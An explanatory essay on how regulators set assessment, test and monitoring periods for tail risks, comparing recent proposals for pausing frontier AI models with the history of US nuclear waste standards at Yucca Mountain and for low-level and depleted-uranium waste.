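# Fixed and risk-informed assessment periods for tail risks in AI regulation

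## What an assessment period is and two ways to set one

Rules for dangerous technologies usually set an assessment period, which is how long someone must assess, test or monitor the technology. It may last days, as with safety tests on a new AI model, or many thousands of years, as with calculations about buried nuclear waste. Lawmakers can set the same period for everyone, or they can require a safety result and make the length of the assessment depend on the hazard of the particular site, product or model. The choice matters most for tail risks, which are unlikely but very severe harms, because a dangerous technology can run for years without causing one.

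A proposal for US legislation on AI contains a rule of each kind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. It concerns frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Amodei urged Congress to bar developers from using such a model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days, which would give researchers time to test it and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The first rule lets a developer proceed after a fixed wait, while the second lets it proceed once it has met the threshold, however long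 that takes.

A regulator can require a developer to watch a model for a set number of months or until it has shown a stated level of safety. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to the Greek news site InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This requires a way to measure capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores and that the score misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, whereas anyone can check whether a fixed period of 60 days has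 passed.

### Five different periods

The phrase "assessment period" can mean five things that people often confuse. One is the modelling period, which is how far into the future a risk analysis must reach. US nuclear waste rules call this the compliance period and at one time set it at 10,000 years. Engineers calculate what the waste will do over that time rather than observing it.

A test period, by contrast, consists of real observation before approval or release, and a rule can count it in days or in trials. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains one for AI. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The framework covers only models whose cyber capabilities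 pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency applies. More than four months later, the administration had not published the framework, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The monitoring period begins after release. Regulators of some medical treatments, for example, tell the maker how many years it must follow patients. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for new risks. According to the paper, such monitoring is required by both the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A requirement to monitor doesn't set how long monitoring must last unless someone states when it may stop.

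The reassessment interval is the longest time that may pass between two assessments of the same technology, such as the year between roadworthiness inspections for cars. AI developers sometimes promise to repeat an assessment without saying how often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, found that Meta outlines periodic exercises for thinking through how its models could cause harm but does not define the period. The last of the five, the retention period, is how long an organisation must keep its logs and records. If a shop's security camera overwrites its footage after 30 days, and the owner notices a theft 40 days after it happened, the footage of the theft no longer exists.

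These lengths need not match, and one is a poor guide to another. A laboratory burns a sample fire door for an hour or so, and doors of that design then hang in buildings for decades. Engineers can use the test to draw conclusions about those decades only because they have a theory of how the door behaves in a fire and how it ages. A developer that tests a model for 30 days likewise needs a further argument before it can claim anything about the model's third year in use.

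### Fixed, risk-informed and mixed forms

A fixed period is written into the rule and is the same for everyone the rule covers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes 60 to 90 days, which would be a fixed period if Congress settled on one number. Anthropic plans to try a shorter period for the same step on itself, with 14 days between the end of a frontier model's training and its use in research on later models, as InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

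Fixed periods can also change for reasons unrelated to hazard. A draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, but the signed order reduced this to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The reduction is weak evidence against the 30-day period, since the original 90 days may have had no better basis.

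A risk-informed period is based on an analysis of the particular site, product or model. OpenAI describes something close to this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to outside customers. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its safety standards required more time, and the length of the delay depended on those standards. OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) sets the goal as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. OpenAI admits that developers will struggle to make these as rigorous as safety cases in aviation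 or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. For now OpenAI also writes the standard and judges whether its own model meets it, an arrangement no nuclear regulator would accept as sufficient.

Two mixed forms lie between these. One is the graded period, in which the rule sets several fixed periods and the hazard of the case determines which one applies. The June executive order is a simple example, with up to 30 days for models above the cyber threshold and none for models below it. Whether a period applies then depends entirely on the threshold, so a model just below it has no wait.

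The other mixed form is the default with an alternative, a fixed period that applies unless the regulated party justifies a different one. A law might set 90 days and let a developer argue for 45, with the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's delay of its next model partly resembles this form, except that the period could be lengthened but not shortened. The company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. According to UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued. The six weeks are useful because of this safety work, since waiting alone would not reduce the hazard.

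An assessment period and a performance objective are separate parts of a rule, and many rules contain both. A performance objective sets a result, such as a maximum dose or failure rate, and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. For example, a nuclear waste rule can cap the radiation dose to people living nearby (the objective) for a fixed 10,000 years (the period). It could instead apply the same cap for as long as the analysis of the site shows a significant dose, which would make the period risk-informed without changing the objective.

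### Where "risk-informed, performance-based" comes from

The vocabulary comes largely from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear materials. Its staff sent the commissioners a final draft of definitions, *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1998), in June 1998, and the Commission approved the revised NRC *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) the following March. The NRC wanted common definitions because it was changing its methods. Most of its rules were written before it had numerical estimates of accident risk, which for reactors began with a study in 1975.

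The white paper treats risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The older rules were deterministic. Engineers chose a set of accidents and required safety systems that could handle them, so the rules explicitly addressed only the first and third questions. Likelihood influenced which accidents they chose, but nobody quantified it.

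Under a risk-informed approach, regulators consider the results of a risk assessment together with other factors, such as safety margins and independent layers of protection. The NRC does not endorse a risk-based approach, in which regulators decide from the numerical results alone, because those results are uncertain and the analysis may be incomplete. A calculated probability covers only the scenarios that the analysts thought of. This objection seems at least as strong for frontier AI models, whose developers have had far less time than reactor engineers to learn how their systems fail.

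Performance-based regulation is a separate idea, and a regulator can adopt it without any risk analysis. Another NRC document gives the example of the emergency diesel generators that supply a plant with power during a blackout. A prescriptive rule would fix the reassessment interval by ordering maintenance and inspections "at precise time intervals". A performance-based rule would set an objective, such as 95 percent reliability, and leave the operator what the NRC calls considerable freedom in how to reach it, so the operator could inspect as often as the generators turn out to need.

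The NRC's full definition combines the two ideas. In risk-informed, performance-based regulation, the regulator uses risk insights, engineering analysis and judgement, and past performance to focus attention on the most important activities, set objective performance criteria, and develop measurable or calculable quantities for monitoring performance. Licensees get flexibility in how they meet the criteria, in a way that rewards better results, and the regulator bases its decisions mainly on those results. The NRC repeated this wording on its website years later.

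The white paper also requires that failure to meet a performance criterion not in itself create an immediate safety concern. The NRC has explained performance requirements with the example of a law that requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, by whatever mechanism. A skydiver whose parachute has not opened by then has broken the rule but still has time to act. With an AI tail risk, an objective such as "no catastrophic loss of control" has no such margin, since the first measured failure would be the catastrophe. A workable objective would have to concern an earlier failure, such as a model defeating a containment test. The NRC also accepts that nobody can establish objective criteria for some applications, and it considers a performance-based approach infeasible in those cases.

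### How risk adds up over time

Some arithmetic shows why the length of the period matters. Suppose a technology has a probability p of failing in any one year. The chance that it gets through one year is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one failure in T years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1.0% over 10 years, 9.5% over 100 years and 63% over 1,000 years. A standard such as "less than a 2% chance of failure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a period. This technology meets the standard over 10 years but not over 100.

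T can count uses instead of years. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses on average, and people use it a million times a day, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after 1,000 days. At 100 million uses a day, it reaches 63% after ten days. A test or monitoring period fixed in days therefore covers far fewer uses of a little-used model than of a popular one.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. The general quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of failure per unit of time given no failure so far, and it can change. To handle that, one multiplies the yearly chances of survival, each with its own p, and subtracts the product from 1. Here are three invented technologies:

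| Hazard rate | Chance of failure in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Falling: 0.5% in the first year, then half as much each year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rising: zero for ten years, then 1% every year | 0% | 60% | over 99.9% |

A ten-year assessment cannot distinguish the first two technologies, and it ranks the third as the safest. The third has a hazard of zero for ten years and 1% a year afterwards, so it passes any ten-year assessment, however strict the limit or careful the work. Over 100 years it is by far the worst of the three.

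Falling hazards are typical of manufacturing defects, which tend to show up early. A short fixed period suits them. The second technology, for example, has only about a one in 100,000 chance of ever failing once it has survived its first ten years. Rising hazards are typical of wear and corrosion. With a constant hazard, a technology that has survived ten years is exactly as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. Those ten years can still be evidence that p is small, though weaker evidence than one might hope (see "How much testing shows that a failure is rare").

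It is unclear which shape describes a frontier AI model. Developers lower the hazard by repairing flaws that early users find. The hazard rises when users connect the model to new tools, attackers learn its weaknesses, or new reasoning techniques make it more capable after training, as they can. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do, and is not a fixed probability of disaster like a roll of dice. If he is right, an estimate of p made at release goes out of date as they act.

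One response is to keep estimating the risk. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for continually estimating the risk of a deployed AI system, surveys monitors that raise an alarm when a stream of safety signals shows risk above a threshold. Such an alarm can act as a trigger, an event that requires a new assessment regardless of the schedule. A trigger of this kind works only if warning signs come before the harm. If the third technology in the table showed no warning signs during its ten quiet years, a monitor would not raise an alarm until the hazard had arrived.

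Risk is traditionally defined as probability multiplied by consequences. Suppose that a failure of any of the three technologies would kill 10,000 people, and that people abandon a technology after one failure. Over 100 years, the expected deaths are about 950 for the constant hazard, 100 for the falling one and 6,000 for the rising one. An assessment that stops at year 10 counts about 100, 100 and zero, so it leaves out all of the expected deaths from the rising hazard.

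A ten-year cut-off counts a minor injury in year 10 in full but gives a disaster in year 11 no weight. The discount rates economists often apply to future harms shrink them gradually, so a large enough disaster in year 11 would still dominate the total. The error from a cut-off also grows with the severity of the harm. If a failure killed ten people instead of 10,000, the cut-off would leave out about six expected deaths in the rising case, and regulators could lengthen the period after the first accident. If it killed 10,000, doing so after the first accident would be too late to avert the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

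## Yucca Mountain and the move from 10,000 years to a million

The US government planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Most of it was spent fuel from nuclear power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited the radiation from the site for a fixed modelling period of 10,000 years. After the EPA lost a lawsuit in 2004, it extended the period to a million years. The dispute was about whether a regulator may stop the analysis before the time of greatest risk.

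Some of the waste would outlast either period. Neptunium-237 takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity, and iodine-129 takes 17 million. Engineers planned to place the waste in metal containers under drip shields, in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Once the containers failed, water could carry radioactive material down to the groundwater that people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley use. Like the rising hazard in the table above, this one stays very low while the containers hold and grows after they fail.

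### The 10,000-year limit and the Academy's objection

EPA's usual assessment period was already 10,000 years when Congress turned to Yucca Mountain, according to *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit decision that later overturned that period for the site. EPA had used it in its 1985 general standards for nuclear waste repositories. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department, which would build the repository, to study only Yucca Mountain. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then ordered EPA to write standards for that site alone and required them to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings and recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government. The outcome of the lawsuit depended on that phrase.

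The Academy's committee reported in 1995 that it had found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years "or any other value". It thought people might not face the greatest risk until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the waste was buried. It also judged that scientists could model most of the physical and geological processes for as long as the basic geology stayed stable, which at Yucca Mountain means about a million years. It therefore advised EPA to assess the risk at its peak, whenever that came within the period of geological stability, which makes the assessment period risk-informed but capped at about a million years.

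The committee also complained that the 10,000-year limit made compliance rather easy. It admitted that choosing a period raises policy questions it had not addressed. For instance, EPA might want to treat radioactive and other long-lived hazardous waste alike.

EPA's 2001 rule kept the 10,000-year period anyway. It required the Energy Department to show a reasonable expectation that, during that period, a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres south of the repository would receive a radiation dose from it of no more than 15 millirem a year. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The hypothetical person is assumed to eat and drink much as local people do today, in ways that lead to fairly high exposure. The department also had to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years and publish it in an environmental impact statement, but no limit applied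 to it.

EPA defended the 10,000-year period partly by precedent. It already used that period for other long-lived hazardous waste and for other repositories holding the same kinds of nuclear waste, and many foreign programmes used it too. It said no radiation programme anywhere had regulated out to the time of peak dose. EPA also argued that the shorter period put more emphasis on things people can control, such as repository design. Its main concern was uncertainty. Computer models can calculate a dose for the year 300,000, but EPA did not consider such numbers reliable enough for a legal decision, because the climate and the way people live could change so much. The Energy Department agreed, and warned that a much longer period would be unprecedented, unworkable and probably impossible to implement.

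The precedents are the weakest part of this case. The use of 10,000 years in other rules doesn't show that this period suits a site where the risk peaks later, and the Academy had objected to it in the general standards too. The design argument is better, because today's engineers can still change the containers, though not the rock. But a regulator can give the early years special weight without ignoring the later ones, as EPA eventually did.

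### What the court decided

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year period. The judges found it unclear from the 1992 statute how closely EPA had to follow the Academy, so under the case law of the time EPA's interpretation would stand if it was reasonable. EPA did not have to copy the Academy's advice, but it had considered that advice and then adopted the period the Academy had rejected. The court found that this could not reasonably be called "consistent" with the advice.

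The court rejected all of EPA's replies. EPA noted that the Academy had acknowledged that policy matters, but the judges did not think a general remark could cancel a specific recommendation. EPA also cited the Academy's statement that nobody can predict human society more than a few hundred years ahead, but the Academy had recommended the longer period anyway. Finally, EPA pointed out that its rule required a calculation of the peak dose. The court answered that the Academy wanted compliance judged at the peak, and the rule set no limit on the dose at that point.

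The D.C. Circuit ruled narrowly, rejecting the 10,000-year period under the statute and leaving undecided Nevada's separate argument that the period was arbitrary. It did not hold that longer periods are always better or that 10,000 years was unsafe. The judges said that it might have been a very different case if EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns, and that EPA could ask Congress for permission to depart from the Academy's advice. If the statute had not required the standards to be consistent with that advice, EPA might well have won, since another appeals court had accepted 10,000 years in the general standards in 1987.

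*Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* (Physics Today, 2004) reported that both sides claimed victory. The energy secretary was pleased that the court had dismissed every challenge to the choice of site, while Nevada's attorney general declared the project "stopped in its tracks". According to the magazine, none of the parties was advocating a standard that covered hundreds of thousands of years. This seems to conflict with the court record, which shows that Nevada had urged EPA in 1999 to cover the time of peak dose. Nevada also opposed the repository altogether, and a standard that covers a longer period is harder to meet. Whatever the science, a project's opponents have a reason to favour a long period and its builders a short one.

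### A second limit, out to a million years

Some commenters told EPA that the court had practically shown it how to keep the 10,000-year period with a better explanation. EPA declined to try, and its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) extended the modelling period to a million years and added a second, looser limit for the time after 10,000 years. In 2005, EPA had proposed a much looser limit for that later period than the one it adopted.

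| Version | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | Calculation required, no limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year, judged by the median projection |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year, judged by the mean projection |

EPA based its proposed limit of 350 millirem on the rough difference between natural background radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado, so the future resident would receive no more in total than some Americans already do. Most commenters opposed the limit, and many objected that natural radiation should not determine how much an engineered facility may add. EPA also could not settle on a background figure for Amargosa Valley, where about 90% of people live in mobile homes and estimates of their exposure to radon, a natural radioactive gas, vary with the method.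 It dropped the approach and chose 100 millirem, the limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for the public.

The Commission means that figure to cover a person's exposure from all artificial sources except medical treatment, accidents and work. Critics said regulators should divide it among the sources a person may encounter. EPA gave all of it to Yucca Mountain because the other sources in the area are negligible today. It is a large assumption that they will stay negligible for hundreds of thousands of years, though any other estimate of what people might build nearby would be a guess.

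*Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2006), by the nuclear engineers Per Peterson, William Kastenberg and Michael Corradini, describes an early projection from the Energy Department's environmental impact statement. The risk peaked after about 60,000 years, when the containers might have degraded. In a worst case, in which future residents irrigated their crops but never tested their water, the dose was of the same order as natural background radiation. The 2001 rule set no limit for that year. A dose of 300 millirem, for example, would have met the proposed limit of 350 but exceeded the final limit of 100. The projection is a poor guide to the final design, however, because the department planned to change both the repository and the model before it applied for a licence. The three engineers expected these changes to lower the doses somewhat.

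EPA kept the 15 millirem limit for the first 10,000 years in case containers failed early. The Energy Department's estimates of how long they would last relied heavily on extrapolation from laboratory tests. But EPA doubted that the early limit would often decide whether a repository passed. A repository that leaked enough to exceed 15 millirem in the first 10,000 years would very probably exceed 100 at some later time, and so fail anyway. Meeting the early limit, however, is no evidence that a repository will meet the later one.

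The Academy had recommended assessing compliance at the time of peak risk, with a limit "on the order of" a million years, which some commenters read as allowing up to ten million. EPA set the period at exactly one million years because it feared endless argument in the licensing hearings over when the peak would come, since small changes in the assumed rate of container failure move the date. EPA thus turned a risk-informed recommendation back into a fixed period, though one based on evidence about the site's rock. It could choose a single number because it was regulating one site, whereas a rule for many sites has to account for different hazards (see "Low-level radioactive waste and a period graded by hazard").

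### What a million-year calculation can show

The Energy Department must show compliance through what EPA calls a performance assessment. Analysts start by listing everything that might affect the repository, such as corrosion, earthquakes and a wetter climate. They drop whatever is too unlikely or would make no significant difference. They then run a computer model of the remaining processes many times, with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. Each run gives a dose for every period. The NRC, which decides on the licence, compares the mean of the runs with the limit. It also examines the data and assumptions behind the runs, because it must reach a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, which is less than proof.

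For tail risks, the most important step is the one in which analysts drop unlikely events. EPA lets them leave out any event with a probability below one in 100 million a year. By the formula in the previous section, such an event has at most a 0.01% chance of happening over 10,000 years and about a 1% chance over a million years, and several such events together could have a higher chance. EPA kept the yearly threshold when it lengthened the period, so the longer analysis can leave out events with a larger total probability. Analysts may also drop a more likely event if it makes little difference in the first 10,000 years, but EPA requires them to include some slow or rare processes, such as general corrosion, earthquakes and volcanic activity.

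The expert estimates that EPA cites for the chance of a volcano disrupting the repository range from about one in a million per year to about one in two billion. The high estimate implies a 1% chance of disruption over 10,000 years and a 63% chance over a million. The low estimate implies a 0.05% chance over a million years. The result depends heavily on both the period and the estimate, and a longer period does not help determine which estimate is right.

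EPA tested its claim that uncertainty grows with time. It took a simplified model of the site and assumed that enough containers had failed to produce a mean dose of 15 millirem in year 10,000. It then ran the model to the peak dose with no further container failures. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentile projections grew about a hundredfold. This is decent evidence that predictions get worse over time, and it probably understates the problem because it leaves out uncertainty about later container failures. But the test modeled a hypothetical repository that was already leaking, and it doesn't identify a year at which the analysis should stop.

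How regulators should respond to growing uncertainty is a harder question. EPA's view in 2001 was that a number nobody can check is a poor basis for a licence. Nobody will ever measure the dose in the year 300,000, and a precise-looking result can hide the assumptions behind it. But a cut-off, like the ten-year one in the previous section, gives later doses no weight at all, which is a strong claim to base on ignorance. If the range of possible doses widens, some of the additional possibilities are worse, so a regulator concerned with severe harms has more reason to look at them.

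EPA also had to decide whether the median or the mean of the modeled doses should meet the limit. Suppose that 90 of 100 model runs give a dose of 5 millirem and the other ten give 2,000. The median is 5, which meets a limit of 100, but the mean is about 205, which does not. EPA first proposed the median for the period after 10,000 years because a few extreme runs, perhaps produced by overcautious assumptions, can dominate the mean. Critics replied that the median would discount the scenarios in which people receive high doses. In response, EPA adopted the mean, which the Academy had recommended. This change was at least as important for tail risks as the extra 990,000 years, since a median ignores the size of any harm that occurs in fewer than half of the runs.

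The best evidence for long calculations is geological. The Academy concluded that the processes at Yucca Mountain had not changed fundamentally over roughly the last two million years, which gives scientists some basis for projecting the next million. The site would still change, because the nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year, or 20 centimetres in 10,000 years and 20 metres in a million. EPA thought 20 centimetres would be harmless but 20 metres might undermine the model. The calculation is weakest for the metal containers, which have no comparable long-term record and whose failure largely determines when the peak dose comes.

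EPA ended up treating projections over hundreds of thousands of years as tests of a repository rather than forecasts, in line with the Academy's warning against reading them as accurate predictions. On this view, a calculation can show which part of the design matters most, and that no known process, within the range of conditions the site has experienced, produces an unacceptable dose. It can't show that the analysts have thought of everything or predict what dose any real person will receive.

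### Fairness to later generations

The Academy described one principle of fairness between generations, under which people in the future should face no greater risk than people would accept today. This principle implies a single limit for all time. But the Academy left the choice of principle open as a matter for social judgment, and EPA used that freedom to set two limits.

By EPA's conversion factor, a limit of 15 millirem a year corresponds to a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about one in 116,000, and a limit of 100 millirem to about one in 17,000. EPA argued that both limits protect people at levels that regulators accept today, because 100 millirem is the current limit for the public. It added that over hundreds of thousands of years the models cannot reliably distinguish a repository that would deliver 15 millirem from one that would deliver somewhat more. Robert Fri, the chairman of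 the Academy's committee, gave EPA some support when he told the Senate, in a personal capacity, that keeping 15 millirem for a million years on top of EPA's cautious assumptions about the person exposed risked being too conservative.

These arguments show that a strict late limit would be hard to apply, but they don't quite show that a loose one is fair. If modelling can't distinguish a dose of 15 millirem from one of 100, a regulator could resolve the doubt in favour of the builders or of the people who will live there, and EPA favoured the builders. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has also suggested giving less weight to distant doses because they are uncertain. This is different from saying that distant people matter less, and the Commission insists that some allowance for uncertainty doesn't reduce protection. Still, the legal limit for a person in the year 200,000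 would be higher. EPA's most persuasive reply is that governments now consider even this limit safe, and that it is enforceable, whereas many other countries treat their late figures as targets.

Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini defended even the 350 millirem proposal by comparing nuclear waste with other hazards. US permits for solid hazardous waste sites typically run for 30 years, and the operator is responsible for less than a century. The three engineers cited work by David Okrent and Leiming Xing of the University of California, Los Angeles, who analyzed an approved site for arsenic, chromium and other metals. If society forgot about the site, people farming there 1,000 years later would have an estimated 30% lifetime chance of cancer from it. They also counted the harm from burning coal, which they considered the obvious alternative to nuclear power.

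The comparison does show that US law treats one kind of waste far more strictly than others. But that is as much a reason to lengthen the period for chemical waste as to shorten the one for nuclear waste, and the Issues in Science and Technology essay itself says the country would be safer if it applied any very long-term standard to all kinds of waste. The essay also suggests that future generations could dig the waste up if they thought it too dangerous, but they could do so only if they knew it was there. EPA warned that a repository might contain its waste for hundreds of generations without their knowledge and then expose later generations who were equally unaware of it.

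### How other countries handled the cut-off

EPA reviewed foreign rules when it wrote its own in 2008. At that time, France limited doses to 25 millirem a year for at least the first 10,000 years. After that, it kept the same number as a reference value, which regulators weighed alongside more qualitative evidence. This avoids a sudden change in the number but does not specify how far a repository may exceed 25 millirem in the later period.

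Sweden asked for a quantitative analysis of the first 1,000 years and for a range of possible scenarios after that. Its guidelines had an unusual stopping rule, under which the risk analysis should continue for as long as it gave important information about how to improve the repository, up to a million years.

Finland limited the radiation dose for as long as regulators could adequately predict human exposure, a period of at least several thousand years. For later times, it limited the amount of radioactive material the repository could release. Analysts therefore don't have to guess where people will live and what they will eat in the distant future, but a limit on releases is a less direct measure of harm to people.

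### The sunset rule of January 2026

The government has never opened a repository at Yucca Mountain, and a recent change to nuclear regulation did not affect the standards for one. An executive order of April 2025 directed the NRC to set expiry dates for certain regulations. The NRC (2025) published its response that December, excluding most of its rules because they are necessary for safety or form part of its licensing system. From the part on Yucca Mountain, it selected section 63.5, which makes only the General Counsel's interpretations of the rules binding, but did not select the dose limits or the two periods.

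The rule took effect on 8 January 2026, except for one provision that the agency withdrew, according to the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026). The listed regulations expire a year later unless the NRC, after taking public comment on their costs and benefits, extends them for up to five years. The expiry date is therefore a default that can be changed, and regulators also set monitoring periods this way (see "Carbon dioxide storage and gene therapy: how long to watch afterwards"). The NRC says it is continuing wider reforms under a separate executive order, so its own licensing rules may still change. The million-year period itself is in EPA's regulation, which the 1992 statute still ties to the Academy's advice.

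## Low-level radioactive waste and a period graded by hazard

Low-level radioactive waste is a broad legal category that includes contaminated clothing, tools and filters, and operators bury it near the surface instead of in deep tunnels. The main US rule for it, Part 61, dates from December 1982. It set performance objectives but did not specify how far ahead an operator had to calculate radiation doses. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a graded period of 1,000 years for most sites and 10,000 years for sites that take significant amounts of long-lived material.

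### Safety objectives without a period

The 1982 rule requires operators to protect the public from leaks and to protect people on and around the site while it operates. They must also protect an "inadvertent intruder", someone who later settles or digs on the site without knowing what is buried there. NRC guidance recognised that the analysis should cover as many years as the hazard lasts, but it left the number to whoever issued the licence.

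In practice this was a state government, because states can take over much of this licensing by agreement with the NRC. The four sites operating today are in Utah, Washington, Texas and South Carolina, and each state licenses its own. The NRC's *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, a draft that agency staff sent to the commissioners in 2024, reports that one state required a 500-year analysis and another required an analysis up to the peak dose, which in practice meant a million years. It does not name the two states.

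The 500-year period suited its site. The 1982 rule sorts waste into classes A, B and C in order of increasing hazard, and the site took only Class A. The rule's designers expected even Class B waste to decay to acceptable levels in about 300 years. The site's groundwater was also undrinkable, which removed one of the main ways buried waste can reach people.

Analysis up to the peak dose is also defensible, because the state doesn't have to decide in advance whether the waste is short-lived. The analysis reaches the worst year either way, and if the waste is short-lived, that year comes early and the remaining years add little work. The National Academy of Sciences gave similar advice for Yucca Mountain.

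The states' different periods caused a problem, even though each choice made sense locally. A site whose dose would stay well below the limit for 500 years but far exceed it in year 50,000 would pass in the first state and fail in the second, under the same federal objectives. Producers of long-lived waste would then have a reason to prefer the site whose regulator used the shorter period. The 500-year period also depended on the kind of waste the site took, but the federal rule did not lengthen it if the waste changed.

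### Why depleted uranium did not fit

Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has extracted most of the uranium-235 that reactors need. The NRC based its 1982 limits on a survey of waste producers and on the waste it expected up to the year 2000. According to its website, it considered only the types of uranium waste that licensees typically buried at the time, which did not include large quantities of depleted uranium. The American Nuclear Society (2026) traces the current proposal to October 2005, when the commissioners ruled in a case about a proposed enrichment plant and told their staff to consider whether such large quantities justified changing the waste classes.

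The 1982 tables do not list uranium, and waste that contains none of the listed materials counts as Class A. A state therefore could not have excluded depleted uranium just by restricting its site to Class A waste.

Most low-level waste becomes less dangerous with time. Caesium-137, for example, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a thousandth is left after 300 years. Depleted uranium instead becomes more dangerous, much like the hazard in the first section. Its main component, uranium-238, has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years and decays through a chain of other radioactive materials, including uranium-234 (with a half-life of about 245,000 years), thorium-230 (75,000 years) and radium-226 (1,600 years), which produces radon gas. Processing removes most of these decay products, and they then build up again very slowly.

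The speed follows from the half-lives. Let A be the activity of a decay product, meaning its number of decays per second, and P the activity of the material that produces it. A then changes at a yearly rate of

λ(P − A), where λ = 0.693 / half-life of the product

If depleted uranium starts with uranium-234 at 18% of the activity of uranium-238, a typical figure, and with no thorium-230 or radium-226, the radium grows as follows:

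| Years after burial | Radium-226 as a share of its eventual maximum |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% |

A 1,000-year analysis misses almost all of this growth, and a 10,000-year analysis misses most of it. The NRC staff estimated that radioactive material in depleted uranium takes about 10,000 years or longer to come within a factor of ten of its peak concentration, depending on the initial mixture. In the calculation above, radium takes about 60,000 years to get that close.

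Many countries avoid the question of how far ahead to look. Almost every country that the NRC staff reviewed either restricts how much of this waste operators can bury near the surface or bans near-surface burial of long-lived waste. Most set numerical limits on concentration. A single limit for many sites is easy to check, but it has to be strict enough for the worst site, so it may exclude waste that a better site could hold safely.

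### How the 2026 proposal grades the period

A draft NRC notice, apparently from 2013, defended a compliance period of 10,000 years. The NRC's 2015 proposal instead set a compliance period of 1,000 years, followed by a "protective assurance period" up to 10,000 years with a target for keeping doses low. After receiving about 2,400 comment letters, the staff rewrote the rule. A later NRC definition, apparently from 2016, gave sites a period of either 1,000 or 10,000 years depending on their waste. The commissioners sent the rewritten rule back for revision in 2017.

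The July 2026 version keeps the two periods, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026). An operator must first establish which one applies. The 2024 draft defines a significant quantity of long-lived material as an amount and concentration that could violate the performance objectives if released. It gives 10 metric tons or more of depleted uranium as an example.

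Under that draft, an operator that wants to use the 1,000-year period gives its regulator a technical justification. A simple evaluation of the site's inventory can be enough. If the justification becomes too complicated, the staff suggest using the 10,000-year period, which therefore resembles a default, with 1,000 years as the alternative. The NRC published revised guidance on these analyses alongside the July proposal.

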